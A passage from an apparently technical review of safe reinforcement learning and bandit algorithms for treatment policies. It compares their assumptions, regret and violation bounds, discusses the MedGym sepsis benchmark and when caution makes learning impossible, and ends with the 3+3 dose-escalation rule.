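Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, assume that every state has a treatment that satisfies the limit, and that clinicians know this treatment and its expected harm. Their algorithm, SLUCB-QVI, certifies treatments in much the same way as LC-LUCB, but it ranks them by their highest plausible benefit over the rest of the patient's course. It calculates this benefit backwards from the last decision.

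With high probability, the algorithm never breaks the limit. If $d$ is the number of features, its regret is at most of order $\kappa\sqrt{d^3H^4K}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $\kappa$ is a constant that depends on the safety constraint. Since the benefit of one decision is at most 1, regret can never exceed $HK$. With two features, 20 decisions per patient and $\kappa = 1$, the bound falls below $HK$ only after about 3,200 patients, even ignoring constants.

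The proof requires benefit, harm and the probabilities of the next state to be linear in the features. Like LC-LUCB's regret bound, it also requires every mixture of the safe treatment and any other treatment to be available.

If clinicians do not know the baseline's exact harm, the policy must first measure the safety margin, as with LC-LUCB. Amani and colleagues show that the number of baseline uses this takes at each step of the course is at least $16\log K$ divided by the squared margin. With $K = 1{,}000$ patients and a margin of 0.2, that is about 2,760 uses per step. If each patient goes through a step only once, the trial would end before anybody received a new treatment at that step.

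The assumption that every state has a known safe treatment is harder to accept for a course of treatment than for a single decision. Standard care may be safe for a patient who has just arrived, but the theorem requires a safe treatment for every condition the patient might later develop. In the insulin example, no safe treatment exists when glucose is 90 and will fall by 30. The theorem therefore does not apply when an earlier decision leaves the patient with no safe treatment, which is the problem that distinguishes a course of treatment from a series of separate decisions.

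Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, consider problems where states as well as treatments can be unsafe. Their algorithm is safe at each step and has regret of order $dH^3\sqrt{dK}/\Delta_c$, where $\Delta_c$ is a safety parameter. Doubling $H$, the number of decisions per patient, multiplies this bound by eight.

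Shi and colleagues require a known network of safe transitions instead of a safe treatment for every state. These transitions are combinations of a state, a treatment and a next state that are all within the limit. According to Xiong and colleagues, Shi's group also assumes that the designers know which next states each treatment can lead to. Clinicians might be able to list these states for an established drug, but a new drug is tested in trials in large part to find out what it can do to patients.

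### Learning without a known safe treatment

If nobody knows a safe treatment, the first patient may be harmed whatever the algorithm does. Wei and colleagues therefore limit the sum of violations. Their algorithm, LSVI-AE, requires a safe treatment to exist in every state but does not need to know which one it is. It chooses the treatment that maximizes

$$Q(s,a) - Z \max\{\hat g(s,a),\, 0\},$$

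where $Q$ is the highest plausible future benefit, $\hat g$ is the lowest plausible amount by which harm exceeds the limit, and $Z$ is a penalty. The penalty starts at 1, grows with each observed violation, and is at least 50 by the 51st patient. Suppose one treatment has a plausible benefit of 12 but exceeds the limit by at least 0.1, while another has a benefit of 8 and may be safe. The first patient gets the riskier treatment, which scores 11.9 against 8. By the 51st patient its score is at most 7, and the algorithm prefers the other.

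Wei and colleagues call this aggressive exploration. They argue that testing apparently risky actions early makes the large majority of later episodes safer. When harm is linear, the violation sum grows as $H\sqrt{dK}$. For 1,000 patients with 20 decisions each and ten features, the sum is about 2,000, or 0.1 per decision, ignoring constants. They prove that any algorithm's worst-case sum is at least of order $\sqrt{HK}$, or about 141 here. As under a harm budget, much of the excess harm falls on early patients.

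Xiong and colleagues drop the assumption that every state has a safe treatment. They require only that the patient's first state is not potentially unsafe, so that at least one fully safe course exists. Their algorithm, SUCBVI, records which states have followed each treatment. Before each patient, it applies the backward procedure to this record and avoids the states that look potentially unsafe.

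The list starts empty, so the algorithm treats every action as safe at first. It doesn't learn that a drug can cause cardiac arrest until a patient who took the drug has one. From then on, it also avoids earlier states from which every known treatment might lead to cardiac arrest.

Its violation sum grows as $\sqrt{ST}$, where $S$ is the number of states and $T = HK$ is the total number of decisions. No algorithm can improve on that order in the worst case. For a model with 750 states, as in the sepsis simulation described earlier, and 20 decisions per patient, the bound is about 3,900 for 1,000 patients, or 0.19 per decision. With 50,000 patients, it falls to 0.03 per decision. The average excess shrinks towards zero, but the theorem does not guarantee safety at any particular step.

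Xiong and colleagues also prove a bound that does not grow with the number of patients. It contains the term $S^2AH^2$, where $A$ is the number of treatments. With 25 treatments, this term is about 5.6 billion, whereas treating 1,000 patients involves only 20,000 decisions.

### FlexDOME and a near-constant violation

In *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, Zuo, Wang and He (2026) get a much smaller violation sum by using a weaker constraint. Their FlexDOME algorithm limits each patient's expected total, so safe decisions can offset a dangerous one in the same patient, but not a violation in another patient.

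FlexDOME belongs to a family of methods that penalize harm. The penalty rises after the policy breaks the safety limit and falls when harm is below it, so the policy tends to swing between too much risk and too much caution. FlexDOME dampens these swings and uses a stricter limit than the real one. The gap between the two limits starts large and shrinks as data accumulate, but never faster than the remaining errors do. The sum of violations therefore stays nearly constant, growing only by logarithmic factors as the policy treats more patients.

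The tradeoff is slower learning. Regret grows as $K^{5/6}$, which is about 316 for 1,000 patients, compared with 32 for a bound that grows as $\sqrt{K}$. At the $K^{5/6}$ rate, halving the average loss per patient takes 64 times as many patients. Zuo and colleagues list earlier methods whose regret and violation sum both grow as $\sqrt{K}$, so designers have to choose between less total harm and faster improvement.

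FlexDOME does not need to know a safe policy in advance, but there must be one that satisfies the constraint with some margin, and the algorithm takes the size of that margin as an input. It starts by choosing among all treatments with equal probability, which would be unacceptable in a clinic if any of them were dangerous. Zuo and colleagues give automated anaesthesia as an example of a setting where even a few severe breaches could cause irreversible harm. Their constraint would not prevent such breaches, because it applies to expected totals.

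| Algorithm | What must be true or known beforehand | Guarantee on harm |
|---|---|---|
| SLUCB-QVI (Amani and colleagues) | A known safe treatment in every state | Within the limit at every step, with high probability |
| LSVI-AE (Wei and colleagues) | An unknown safe treatment in every state | Violation sum of order $H\sqrt{dK}$ |
| SUCBVI (Xiong and colleagues) | A first state that is not potentially unsafe | Violation sum of order $\sqrt{ST}$ |
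| FlexDOME (Zuo and colleagues) | An unknown policy that meets the limit with room to spare | Nearly constant sum of excesses in patients' expected totals |

### Being able to return

A policy that must not break the limit at all can instead restrict itself to states from which it knows a way back. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, define this requirement formally. Let $S_0$ be a set of states known to be safe, $\bar S$ the larger set of states that the data certify as safe, and $f(s,a)$ the state that follows $s$ under treatment $a$. Starting with $R_0 = S_0$, they repeatedly add the states that are one step away:

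$$R_n = R_{n-1} \cup \{\, s \in \bar S : f(s,a) \in R_{n-1} \ \text{ for some treatment } a \,\}.$$

If the number of states is finite, this process ends with a set that contains every certified state from which the patient can return to $S_0$ without passing through an uncertified one. In the insulin example, let $S_0$ contain all glucose values from 80 to 180 with no active insulin. After a dose of 2.5 units at 180, the patient passes through 155, 130 and 105 and reaches 80 with no active insulin, so the dose is allowed. A dose of 3 units is not allowed, because the patient would then have no safe way back to $S_0$.

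Requiring that patients can return to $S_0$ is stricter than requiring that they avoid potentially unsafe states. A patient may remain well for years after an organ is removed but cannot return to any state with that organ. Designers can avoid this problem by including stable post-surgical states in $S_0$, if they already know how to treat patients in those states safely.

The definition assumes that each treatment leads to exactly one next state, and Xiong and colleagues note that the designers must know which one. With patients, the policy would have to check every likely next state, and the way back might depend on what happens at each step. Reliable rescue treatments are valuable because a single one can make many states acceptable. For example, if a treatment almost always reverses severe low blood pressure, the policy can try drug doses that sometimes cause it.

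### Certifying whole policies

A policy can also look ahead by simulating complete courses of treatment in a model learned from data. ActSafe, which As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024) present in a paper of the same name, uses a Gaussian process to learn how states change. It keeps the set $\mathcal{M}_n$ of all models still compatible with the data and calculates the highest expected total harm of a policy $\pi$ under any of them:

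$$P_n(\pi) = \max_{f \in \mathcal{M}_n} J_c(\pi, f).$$

The algorithm starts from a set of policies already known to satisfy the limit $d$ on this total. It adds a new policy $\pi$ if some policy $\pi'$ in the set satisfies $P_n(\pi') + D(\pi,\pi') \le d$, where $D$ bounds how much more harm $\pi$ could do than $\pi'$. For a fixed number of episodes, it ignores benefit and runs whichever safe policy visits the states the model is least certain about, which enlarges the set. It then chooses the most beneficial policy in the set. As and colleagues note that pursuing only benefit might never expand the set far enough to include the best policy.

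The limit applies to an episode's expected total harm, but designers can use it to control individual steps. Suppose harm counts the hours in which glucose is below 70, and the expected total may be at most 0.01. By Markov's inequality, the chance that a patient has one or more such hours is at most 1%. Since the calculation covers the whole course, it also accounts for potentially unsafe states. The theorem requires harm to change smoothly with glucose, so each hour's count would have to rise gradually from 0 to 1 as glucose fell toward 70, which makes the limit slightly stricter.

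Such a small limit leaves very little room for new policies. The bound $D$ contains a term proportional to the square of the number of steps. Suppose a course has 24 hourly decisions, a known policy has a worst-case total of 0.005, and a unit of insulin changes the next reading by up to one standard deviation of the noise. Because of this term, a new policy must then differ from the known one by less than 0.00001 units of insulin at each decision. A sharper bound might allow larger changes.

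As and colleagues also assume that the designers know the harm of every state and treatment, so only the changes between states are unknown. This is reasonable for glucose but not for the side effects of a new drug. They report that a practical version, which learns from camera images, has significantly fewer violations than other methods in simulated control tasks. That is a weaker claim than the theorem, which rules out all violations with high probability.

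### A benchmark of simulated intensive care patients

In *MedGym*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) built a test environment for treatment policies that includes an explicit measure of harm at each decision. They fitted 770 models of individual sepsis patients to intensive care records. Each model combines simple physiological equations with neural networks and tracks six measurements, including oxygen saturation, urine output and lactate, which rises when tissues get too little oxygen. The policy controls oxygen, intravenous fluids and a vasopressor.

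The policy makes 20 decisions over a 96-hour run, either every 4.8 hours or at intervals of 0.5 to 36 hours that it chooses. It should reduce an organ failure score based on the SOFA scale, on which higher is worse. Harm at each decision is the number of these three criteria the patient meets: too high a vasopressor dose, lactate of at least 4 mmol/L, and oxygen saturation of 88% or less.

The safety-constrained algorithms should keep mean harm over the 20 decisions at or below 0.1, which allows two breaches per patient. This constraint also measures harm only when a decision is made. Suppose lactate is 3.0 and a vasopressor dose raises it by 0.3 an hour. Lactate is below the limit of 4 when the policy chooses the dose, exceeds it after a little over three hours, and reaches 4.4 before the next scheduled decision. Wang and colleagues therefore separately report the share of time that lactate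 stays below 4.

The policies were tested on 70 patient models. Some had been trained on a model of the same patient, and others on a model of a cluster of similar patients or of all training patients. The table gives the average share of time that lactate was below 4, with treatment decisions every 4.8 hours. The policies in both columns were trained with the same learning method, TRPO.

| Training model | With the safety constraint | Without it |
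|---|---|---|
| The same patient | 97.5% | 93.2% |
| Similar patients | 91.5% | 92.2% |
| All training patients | 89.2% | 91.2% |

The constraint improved safety only for policies trained on the same patient. Safety improved by a similar amount, five to seven points, when the policy chose its own intervals and when it was trained with a second learning method. The small differences for the other policies could be due to chance, since results varied widely between patients and each policy was trained only once. Even with the constraint, the policy trained on all patients left lactate at or above the limit for an average of 10.4 of 96 hours.

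That policy is the most relevant one for a new patient, because to train on a model of the same patient, developers would need a record of treatment that has not happened yet. Wang and colleagues therefore describe the same-patient results as an upper bound on what personalization could achieve.

The averages also don't show how much patients differed. Most never exceeded the lactate limit, while a few who started with high lactate accounted for most of the excess. A patient who arrives with lactate above 4 has exceeded the limit before the first decision, which violates Xiong and colleagues' assumption about the first state. For such patients, a limit on the harm that treatment adds would make more sense.

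Policies that treated patients better were not always safer. One algorithm without a safety constraint achieved a lower average organ failure score than the constrained policy in the top row of the table (5.4 versus 6.4), but it kept lactate below 4 only 90.3% of the time.

A smaller test used ten simulated patients with acute low blood pressure. Policies trained on all patients kept blood pressure above the minimum only about 53% of the time, even with a constraint on harm. The definition of harm did not include low blood pressure, which affected only the benefit signal, so the constraint could not directly enforce the safety measure that the study reported.

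### What the simulator cannot show

The benchmark measures the safety of policies after training, so its results are weak evidence of how much harm they do while learning. Each constrained TRPO policy trained for 200,000 decisions, or 10,000 complete courses of treatment with 20 decisions each. The penalty for harm rises only after average harm has exceeded its limit, so some of those courses may have been dangerous. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a language-model experiment in which a method of the same general type repeatedly exceeded its limits during training.

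The simulated patients are also easier to treat than real ones in some ways. Every run lasts the full 96 hours, so no patient dies. Wang and colleagues switched off measurement noise in all their experiments, so the policy sees the six measurements without error. In a hospital, a per-step limit would have to account for both death and measurement error.

The most serious problem is that hospital records show only the treatments doctors chose. A model can reproduce what happened to a patient on a low vasopressor dose and still be wrong about a high dose, which a learning policy may well try. Wang and colleagues warn that validating the models on more such records cannot solve this problem.

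## When does caution make learning impossible?

Caution makes learning impossible when the treatments a policy is allowed to give provide no information about whether any better treatment is safe. The policy then keeps giving inferior treatments, however many patients it treats. More often, learning is possible in principle but needs more patients than a trial could enrol.

### A safe set that cannot grow

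Sridharan and Yoo prove that a policy can be permanently unable to reach the best safe treatment, even if clinicians know the exact expected harm of every treatment it may give. This happens when the best safe treatment is not among those permitted and every treatment outside that group could still exceed the harm limit. Each patient then loses a fixed amount of benefit.

To state this formally, leave patient features aside, so that a treatment's excess over the limit is $f^*(a) = c(a) - \tau$. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of functions that the designers consider possible for $f^*$. Given a set $P^*$ of safe treatments, the functions that match the truth everywhere in $P^*$ are

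$$\mathcal{F}^* = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : f(a) = f^*(a) \ \text{ for every } a \in P^* \}.$$

$P^*$ is a non-expandable safe set if, for every treatment $a$ outside it, some function in $\mathcal{F}^*$ has $f(a) > 0$. Suppose also that the best treatment in $P^*$ has a benefit at least $\gamma$ below that of the best safe treatment. By Proposition 4.6, every algorithm that keeps the limit with high probability then has

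$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) \ge \gamma T .$$

With $\gamma = 0.1$, the loss is at least 100 units over 1,000 patients and 1,000 units over 10,000.

The proof allows the algorithm to use every treatment in $P^*$ from the first patient, which can only help it. The results can reveal at most the exact harm of those treatments. Every function in $\mathcal{F}^*$ is still a candidate after that, and for each treatment outside $P^*$, at least one of these functions puts the harm above the limit, so the algorithm can never certify that treatment.

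This argument has a small exception, because the limit only has to hold with high probability. With one untested drug and $\delta = 0.05$, a trial could begin with a random draw that permits the drug 5% of the time, and the limit would still hold in at least 95% of trials, however harmful the drug is. No algorithm can try the drug more often than that. Until somebody takes it, the data look the same whether it is safe or not, so an algorithm that tried a safe drug in more than 5% of trials would try an unsafe one just as often and violate the guarantee. In at least 95% of trials, therefore, nobody gets the drug and the full loss of $\gamma T$ remains.

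Better information about benefit would not change this result. In Sridharan and Yoo's model, the algorithm receives data after each step on how beneficial every treatment would have been. Their impossibility proof also gives it the benefit of the best safe treatment in advance, so it lacks only information about harm.

### When the only safe action is zero

Sridharan and Yoo give an example in which the policy has just one permitted action. Actions are vectors $a$, and $f^*(a) = \langle f, a \rangle$ for an unknown vector $f$ of length at most 1. At the start, only $a = 0$ is certain to be safe.

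For example, $a$ could list changes to the doses of two drugs that a patient already takes, where harm at the present doses is exactly at the limit. Any change might increase harm, so the only permitted action is zero, which keeps the patient on the present doses. Since $\langle f, 0 \rangle = 0$ for every $f$, the results are equally compatible with every candidate, and zero is still the only permitted action after a million patients.

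At least half of all possible changes are safe, because if raising the first drug's dose and lowering the second's increases harm, doing the opposite reduces it. The policy can't use this because it has no evidence about which of the two changes is harmful. The harm function is linear, and its eluder dimension grows only as $d \log(1/\epsilon)$, so an algorithm with a long-term constraint would learn it quickly.

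Theorem 4.7 of Sridharan and Yoo describes more generally when an algorithm gets stuck. At each step, an optimistic learner proposes a treatment $\tilde a_t$ that might be safe, and the algorithm replaces it with a certified treatment $a_t$. Let $w_t(a)$ be the gap between the highest and lowest harm that the data still allow for treatment $a$. With a fixed benefit for each treatment, the theorem concerns the average of

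$$V_t = r(\tilde a_t) - r(a_t) - \kappa\, w_t(a_t).$$

$V_t$ is the benefit lost through caution minus a credit for information, where the constant $\kappa$ sets the size of the credit. Losing benefit on a treatment can be worthwhile if its harm is uncertain, because the result reduces the uncertainty, but gains nothing if the harm is already clear. If, for some $\kappa > 0$, the long-run average of $V_t$ stays above zero whatever rule the algorithm uses to replace treatments, then no safe algorithm can make its average loss per patient approach zero.

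The proof shows that a non-expandable safe set must exist in that case. It uses a rule that always gives the certified treatment whose harm is least certain. If the eluder dimension is finite, this uncertainty eventually falls below any positive level, so in the limit the policy learns the harm of every certified treatment. Every treatment that can be proved safe from this information joins the set, and the final set cannot grow further. The final set also can't contain a near-optimal treatment, because a rule that kept giving that treatment would have lowered the average of $V_t$.

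The theorem applies only in the limit of infinitely many patients, so it does not predict how a trial with 200 patients will go. Designers can still test for the problem beforehand. For each plausible harm function, they can assume they know exactly how harmful each certified treatment is and check whether that knowledge would certify any new ones. They add those to the certified set and repeat until it stops growing. If the set still excludes the best safe treatment, no sample size will be large enough to certify it.

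### Unrelated treatments

Pacchiano and colleagues point out that a strict per-step limit makes learning impossible when treatments are unrelated. Giving drug A then provides no information about the harm of drug B. Suppose A has a harm of 0.1, the limit is 0.3, and B's harm could be anywhere from 0 to 1. The limit rules out trying B, and giving A never narrows B's range, so the set of treatments known to be safe never grows beyond A. If B in fact has a harm of 0.05 and a benefit 0.2 higher than A's, 10,000 patients on A lose a total of 2,000 units of benefit and suffer more harm than they would on B.

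The same problem can arise between groups of patients. If the designers assume that children may respond to a drug completely differently from adults, data from adults can never show that the drug is safe for children.

LC-LUCB avoids this problem because its regret theorem assumes that patients can take any mixture of standard care and another treatment. Pacchiano and colleagues call this condition star-convexity. If harm is linear, a mixture with a share $p$ of drug B has expected harm of at most $0.1(1-p) + p$, which is within 0.3 for shares up to 22%. Every patient could then take 22% of a dose of B with 78% of the usual dose of A, and clinicians could learn from the results how harmful B is. They cannot do this with an implant, or with two drugs that patients must not combine.

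When harm is nonlinear, mixtures may not help either. A 22% dose of B could be harmless because B is safe, or because B only becomes toxic at 50%. Pacchiano and colleagues therefore do not extend their strict limit to general nonlinear functions.

### Impossible, or only too slow

In the dosing example, harm is 0.4 times the dose and the limit on harm is 0.3, but clinicians know only an upper bound on harm per unit of dose. They have to choose the starting dose using that bound, so if it is 3, the first patients can take no more than 0.1.

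If all patients stay at a starting dose $s$, the policy needs about $37.5/s^2$ patients to certify a dose of 0.5 under the single-check formula. Dividing the starting dose by 10 also divides the effect by 10 but leaves the random variation unchanged, so the policy needs 100 times as many patients.

| Highest harm per unit considered possible | Starting dose | Patients needed if all stay at that dose | Patients needed if the dose rises gradually |
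|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 416 | 230 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 3,750 | 300 |
| 30 | 0.01 | 375,000 | 380 |
| No upper bound | 0 | Never enough | Never enough |

Learning is impossible in the sense of Proposition 4.6 only in the last row. A dose of zero gives no information about the drug, as in Sridharan and Yoo's example. Learning is possible in theory in the second and third rows, but hardly any trial could enrol enough patients if the dose cannot rise before 0.5 is certified.

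Raising the dose gradually makes a low start much less of a handicap. At a dose of 0.1, about 22 patients are enough to rule out a harm per unit of 3, so the dose can begin to rise almost at once. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the estimate always equals the true value, although estimates from very low doses would be extremely noisy. They also use a formula valid for only one check and assume that harm is linear over a 50-fold range of doses. If random variation shrank with the dose, as Dragazis and Pacchiano assume, low doses would be as informative as high ones, but a dose of zero would still provide no information.

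The highest safe dose, 0.75, can never be certified either, but this does not prevent the policy from learning. Its doses can get arbitrarily close to 0.75, and the average loss per patient shrinks towards zero. In a non-expandable safe set, that loss stays at $\gamma$ or more.

### The cost of a small safety margin

A small safety margin slows learning for a similar reason as a low starting dose. If standard care is only just below the limit, the policy can add only a little of anything new, and small additions produce small effects. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that no algorithm can fully avoid this. For any algorithm that keeps the limit, there are benefit and harm weights for which regret is at least the larger of two amounts. The first is about $d\sqrt{T}/59$, where $d$ is the number of features. The second depends on the benefit $r_0$ and the harm $c_0$ of standard care:

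$$\frac{1-r_0}{21\,(\tau - c_0)^2} .$$

Halving the safety margin $\tau - c_0$ quadruples this second amount. The bound applies only if $T$ is at least $d - 1$ and at least $168e/(1-r_0)$ times the bound itself.

Pacchiano and colleagues conclude that if the margin is as small as a constant divided by $\sqrt{T}$ and $r_0$ is at most 0.5, regret must grow in proportion to the number of patients. They describe learning under these conditions as impossible in the worst case. This differs from a non-expandable safe set, because their algorithm would eventually learn with any fixed positive margin if the trial were long enough.

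For a trial of realistic size, the bound guarantees only a tiny loss. With $r_0 = 0.5$ and 1,000 patients, the smallest margin that the theorem covers is about 0.15. At that margin, the guaranteed loss is about 1.1 units across the trial, or 0.001 per patient, whereas standard care could fall short of the best treatment by up to 0.5 per patient. The theorem therefore shows how the difficulty grows as the margin shrinks, but it cannot show that a particular trial will fail. It is also unclear whether the inverse square of the margin is the right rate, since the regret bound for LC-LUCB contains the inverse only to the first power.

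### Assuming more about harm

Designers can allow a stuck safe set to expand by assuming that treatments are related. Suppose they assume only that harm rises by at most 1 per unit of dose, as in the SafeOpt example. Once a dose of 0.3 is known to cause harm of 0.12, patients on a liquid drug can move to 0.48, then to about 0.59, and so on towards 0.75.

If the drug comes only as tablets of 0.3 and 0.5, the same assumption is not enough. The larger tablet could have a harm of 0.32, so the policy can never give it, even though its true harm is 0.20. Assuming linearity would allow the larger tablet, but that is a much stronger claim about the drug. Whether learning is possible can therefore depend on the available tablet sizes and how much the designers will assume.

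When harm is linear in the treatment, Sridharan and Yoo scale down the treatment that an optimistic learner proposes until it is certified safe. If all treatments of size up to $b$ are known to be safe at the start and the uncertainty about the proposed treatment's harm is $w$, they can keep at least $b/(b+w)$ of the proposed treatment, which is half when $b = w = 0.3$. Their regret bound is of order $(d/b)\sqrt{T}$, so it doubles when $b$ is halved and becomes infinite when only the zero treatment is known to be safe at the start.

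They also allow harm to follow a known curve. The bound then grows as the curve's smallest slope shrinks. If harm is nearly flat at first and rises steeply later, the smallest slope is close to zero, and the guarantee is worthless. Such a curve is plausible for a drug that the liver can clear up to some dose but not beyond it.

When there are only a few separate treatments, Sridharan and Yoo assume that any two candidate harm functions differ by at least $\Delta_0$ on some treatment that is safe from the start. Suppose earlier research leaves only two possibilities: either standard care has a harm of 0.1 and the new drug 0.2, or standard care has a harm of 0.2 and the new drug 0.6. Data from about 600 patients on standard care are enough to tell these apart with a 5% risk of error either way, without giving any of them the new drug. But if the truth is a third possibility, in which standard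 care has a harm of 0.1 and the new drug 0.6, the policy will certify a dangerous drug.

### Using earlier data

Data from outside the trial can enlarge the initial safe set. If animal experiments lower the highest plausible harm per unit from 3 to 1, the starting dose in the example rises from 0.1 to 0.3. Certifying a dose of 0.5 as safe from that starting dose then takes about 3,300 fewer patients. The limit now depends on whether the drug affects people as it does the animals.

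Hospital records can supply evidence about an otherwise unrelated drug, but that evidence can be biased by how doctors chose which patients received it. Suppose 300 patients in the records took drug B and had an average harm of 0.15. The one-sided 95% upper bound is 0.22, so B appears to be within the limit of 0.3. If doctors gave B mainly to healthier patients, its harm in the trial population could be 0.35. The policy would then break the limit from the first patient on B, because the confidence calculation does not account for the difference between the two groups of patients.

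Earlier randomized trials avoid this kind of selection, although their participants may differ from the new patients. Using their data protects the patients in the new trial, but the earlier participants bore the risk of exploration by taking the drug when its harm was uncertain.

### Accepting more risk

Raising $\delta$ speeds up learning only where learning is already possible. In the dosing example, the number of patients needed at a dose of 0.3 is proportional to $\ln(1/\delta)$, so it falls from 416 at $\delta = 0.05$ to 224 at $\delta = 0.2$ and 96 at $\delta = 0.5$. Even a guarantee that holds only half the time requires almost a quarter as many patients as one with $\delta = 0.05$. At a dose of zero, no value of $\delta$ helps, apart from the small chance of an initial gamble.

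A temporary harm budget can end the deadlock by letting the policy try a treatment that is not yet certified. Designers could allow drug B for a limited number of volunteers and apply the strict limit to everyone else. By the single-check formula with a limit of 0.3, ruling out B takes about four volunteers if it harms everyone and about 17 if it harms 60%. Certifying B takes about 150 volunteers if it harms 20%, and later patients can then take it under the strict limit.

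The budget ends once B is certified or ruled out, so the total excess harm, all of which falls on the volunteers, does not grow with the length of the trial. Designers also have to fix the maximum number of volunteers in advance, because if a drug's harm is very close to the limit, any allowance could run out before there is a clear result.

### Randomizing who gets the untested drug

Randomization makes it possible to learn about unrelated treatments by applying the limit to the average over a random draw. Suppose standard care has a harm of 0.1, an untested drug has a worst-case harm of 1, and the limit is 0.3. The drug may go to a share $p$ of patients if

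$$0.1(1-p) + 1 \cdot p \le 0.3,$$

so $p$ can be at most 22%. This is the same calculation as for mixing two drugs, but the patients face a different risk. In the mixture, everyone takes 22% of a dose and has an expected harm of at most 0.3. With randomization, 22% of patients take a full dose, and each of them may face the full risk of 1.

Pacchiano and colleagues propose the Optimism-Pessimism Bandit (OPB) algorithm for this setting. Before each patient, it calculates an upper bound on the harm of each treatment. It then chooses the probability of assigning each treatment to maximize plausible benefit while keeping the average upper bound within the limit. The solution is easy to compute because it never needs to mix more than two treatments.

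The permitted share grows as results arrive. If the drug's true harm is 0.2, the single-check formula gives an upper bound of about 0.5 after 17 recipients, and the share can rise to 50%. After 150 recipients, everyone can have the drug. OPB's own bounds are much wider because they must hold at every step. With two treatments, 1,000 patients and $\delta = 0.05$, they would require about 2,400 recipients, more than the trial has.

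A small safety margin slows learning even when the policy randomizes. Pacchiano and colleagues prove a lower bound for this setting that contains the same term, $(1-r_0)/\big(21(\tau-c_0)^2\big)$. With a margin of 0.02 instead of 0.2, the policy can give the untested drug to only about 3% of patients, so results accumulate slowly.

As in the earlier coin toss between treatments A and B, the limit holds only before the draw. A patient who consents at that point accepts a fair lottery, but a limit on the treatment actually given would forbid one of the lottery's outcomes.

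### Bayesian safety

A worst-case harm of 1 may be far more pessimistic than what clinicians believe. Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Invariable Bayesian Safety*, use those beliefs directly. They assume a known probability distribution for the value of each treatment and give standard care a value of 0. The policy chooses treatment $a$ with probability $p(a)$, and the choice is safe if

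$$\sum_a p(a)\, \mathbb{E}[X(a) \mid \mathcal{I}] \ge 0,$$

where $X(a)$ is the treatment's value and $\mathcal{I}$ is all the information so far. Each patient's expected outcome is then at least as good as under standard care. This holds at every step with certainty, if the distributions are right.

In one example, four treatments have expected values of 2, 1, −1 and −2. The policy may not give the third treatment alone, but it may give the first with probability 1/3 and the third with probability 2/3, because the average is then exactly 0. The policy can thus test doubtful treatments by mixing them with promising ones.

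The policy can waste this budget. If it tries the two promising treatments alone and both turn out worse than standard care, it has nothing left to offset the other two and must give standard care forever. With the normal distributions in the example, the chance that both are worse is only about 0.4%. If a treatment turns out better than standard care, the policy can keep using it as an offset until it has tried all the others.

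Bahar and colleagues prove that the best long-run policy pairs any promising treatment with the most promising of the doubtful ones. The result requires that the doubtful treatments can be ranked so that a better one is more likely to exceed any given value. Even this policy can get stuck. If only the fourth treatment is actually better than standard care, tracing the policy's random draws shows that it finds that treatment exactly half of the time.

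Bahar and colleagues also assume that a single use reveals a treatment's value for all later patients. This is unrealistic in medicine, where patients respond differently and one result is weak evidence of a treatment's value. They note that their definition of safety carries over to random outcomes but leave that problem to future work.

A Bayesian limit on harm can be far more permissive than a worst-case limit. Suppose clinicians describe their beliefs about a drug's harm rate with a Beta(1, 3) distribution, which has a mean of 0.25. If the limit on expected harm is 0.3, the first patient may take the drug immediately. If that patient comes to harm, the mean rises to 0.4, and the policy may then give the drug only by randomizing between it and a safer option.

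But under the same beliefs, the drug's true harm rate has a 34% chance of being above 0.3. The Bayesian rule averages over this possibility, whereas LC-LUCB must guard against it. If the clinicians' beliefs are too optimistic, the actual risk is higher. The Bayesian rule suits a drug from a well-studied class better than one with a new mechanism, for which nobody has a sound basis for choosing the distribution.

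### Refusing to explore also harms patients

A critic of strict limits can reply that failing to improve treatment also harms patients. When the safe set cannot be expanded, every patient loses $\gamma$, and if the better treatment saves lives, some patients die who would have survived with it. The limit does not account for these deaths when the harm signal includes only side effects.

The size of this loss depends on how many patients will benefit from what the policy learns. Suppose a new drug has a 10% chance of being safe and better than standard care by 0.1 units per patient, net of side effects, and a 90% chance of harming 60% of patients, compared with 10% on standard care. Suppose also that testing it on 17 patients is enough to tell which is true. Testing the drug then causes $0.9 \times 17 \times 0.5 \approx 7.7$ extra harms on average, and each later patient gains 0.01 units on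 average. If one harm cancels one unit of benefit, testing is worthwhile when there are more than about 765 later patients.

The reply is therefore strong for a common disease, even if the drug will probably fail. It is weaker for a rare disease, or if the drug could cause permanent injury and would bring only modest relief.

The policy should not explore on whichever patient arrives next. A doctor who gives a patient a treatment with an expected harm of 0.6 without consent can't justify it to that patient by citing the benefit to 765 others. This objection is much weaker when informed volunteers accept the risk, particularly if standard care is failing them.

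Designers who find that their safe set cannot grow should say so before the trial and openly choose an exception, such as exploring with a capped number of volunteers. If they instead make a convenient assumption about harm so that the policy can explore, patients may face the same risk without being told.

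## What do clinical trials and online learners tested on patients do in practice?

Most phase I cancer trials choose doses with a counting rule that sets no limit on the probability of harm. Escalation with overdose control, the best-known design that does set a limit, usually allows a 25% chance that a patient's dose is too high. Online learners used to treat people in other settings rely mainly on bounds their designers fixed beforehand.

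### The 3+3 rule

Under the 3+3 rule, three patients take the lowest dose. If none has a dose-limiting toxicity, the next three take the next higher dose. If one does, three more patients take the same dose, and the dose goes up only if none of them has a dose-limiting toxicity. If two or more patients at a dose have one, escalation stops and the investigators recommend the dose below it.

If a dose has a true toxicity rate of $p$, the trial goes on to a higher dose with probability

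$$(1-p)^3 + 3p(1-p)^2 \cdot (1-p)^3 .$$

The first term is the chance of no toxicity in three patients. The second is the chance of one toxicity followed by three patients without any.

| True toxicity rate | Chance of going on to a higher dose |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 60% | 8% |

A dose that harms half of its patients therefore has about a one-in-six chance of passing, in which case the next three patients get a higher dose. On average, about four patients take this dose before the trial moves to a higher one or stops, and two of them have a toxicity. The rule also stops the trial about half the time at a dose with a 30% toxicity rate, which is close to the rate oncologists usually aim for.

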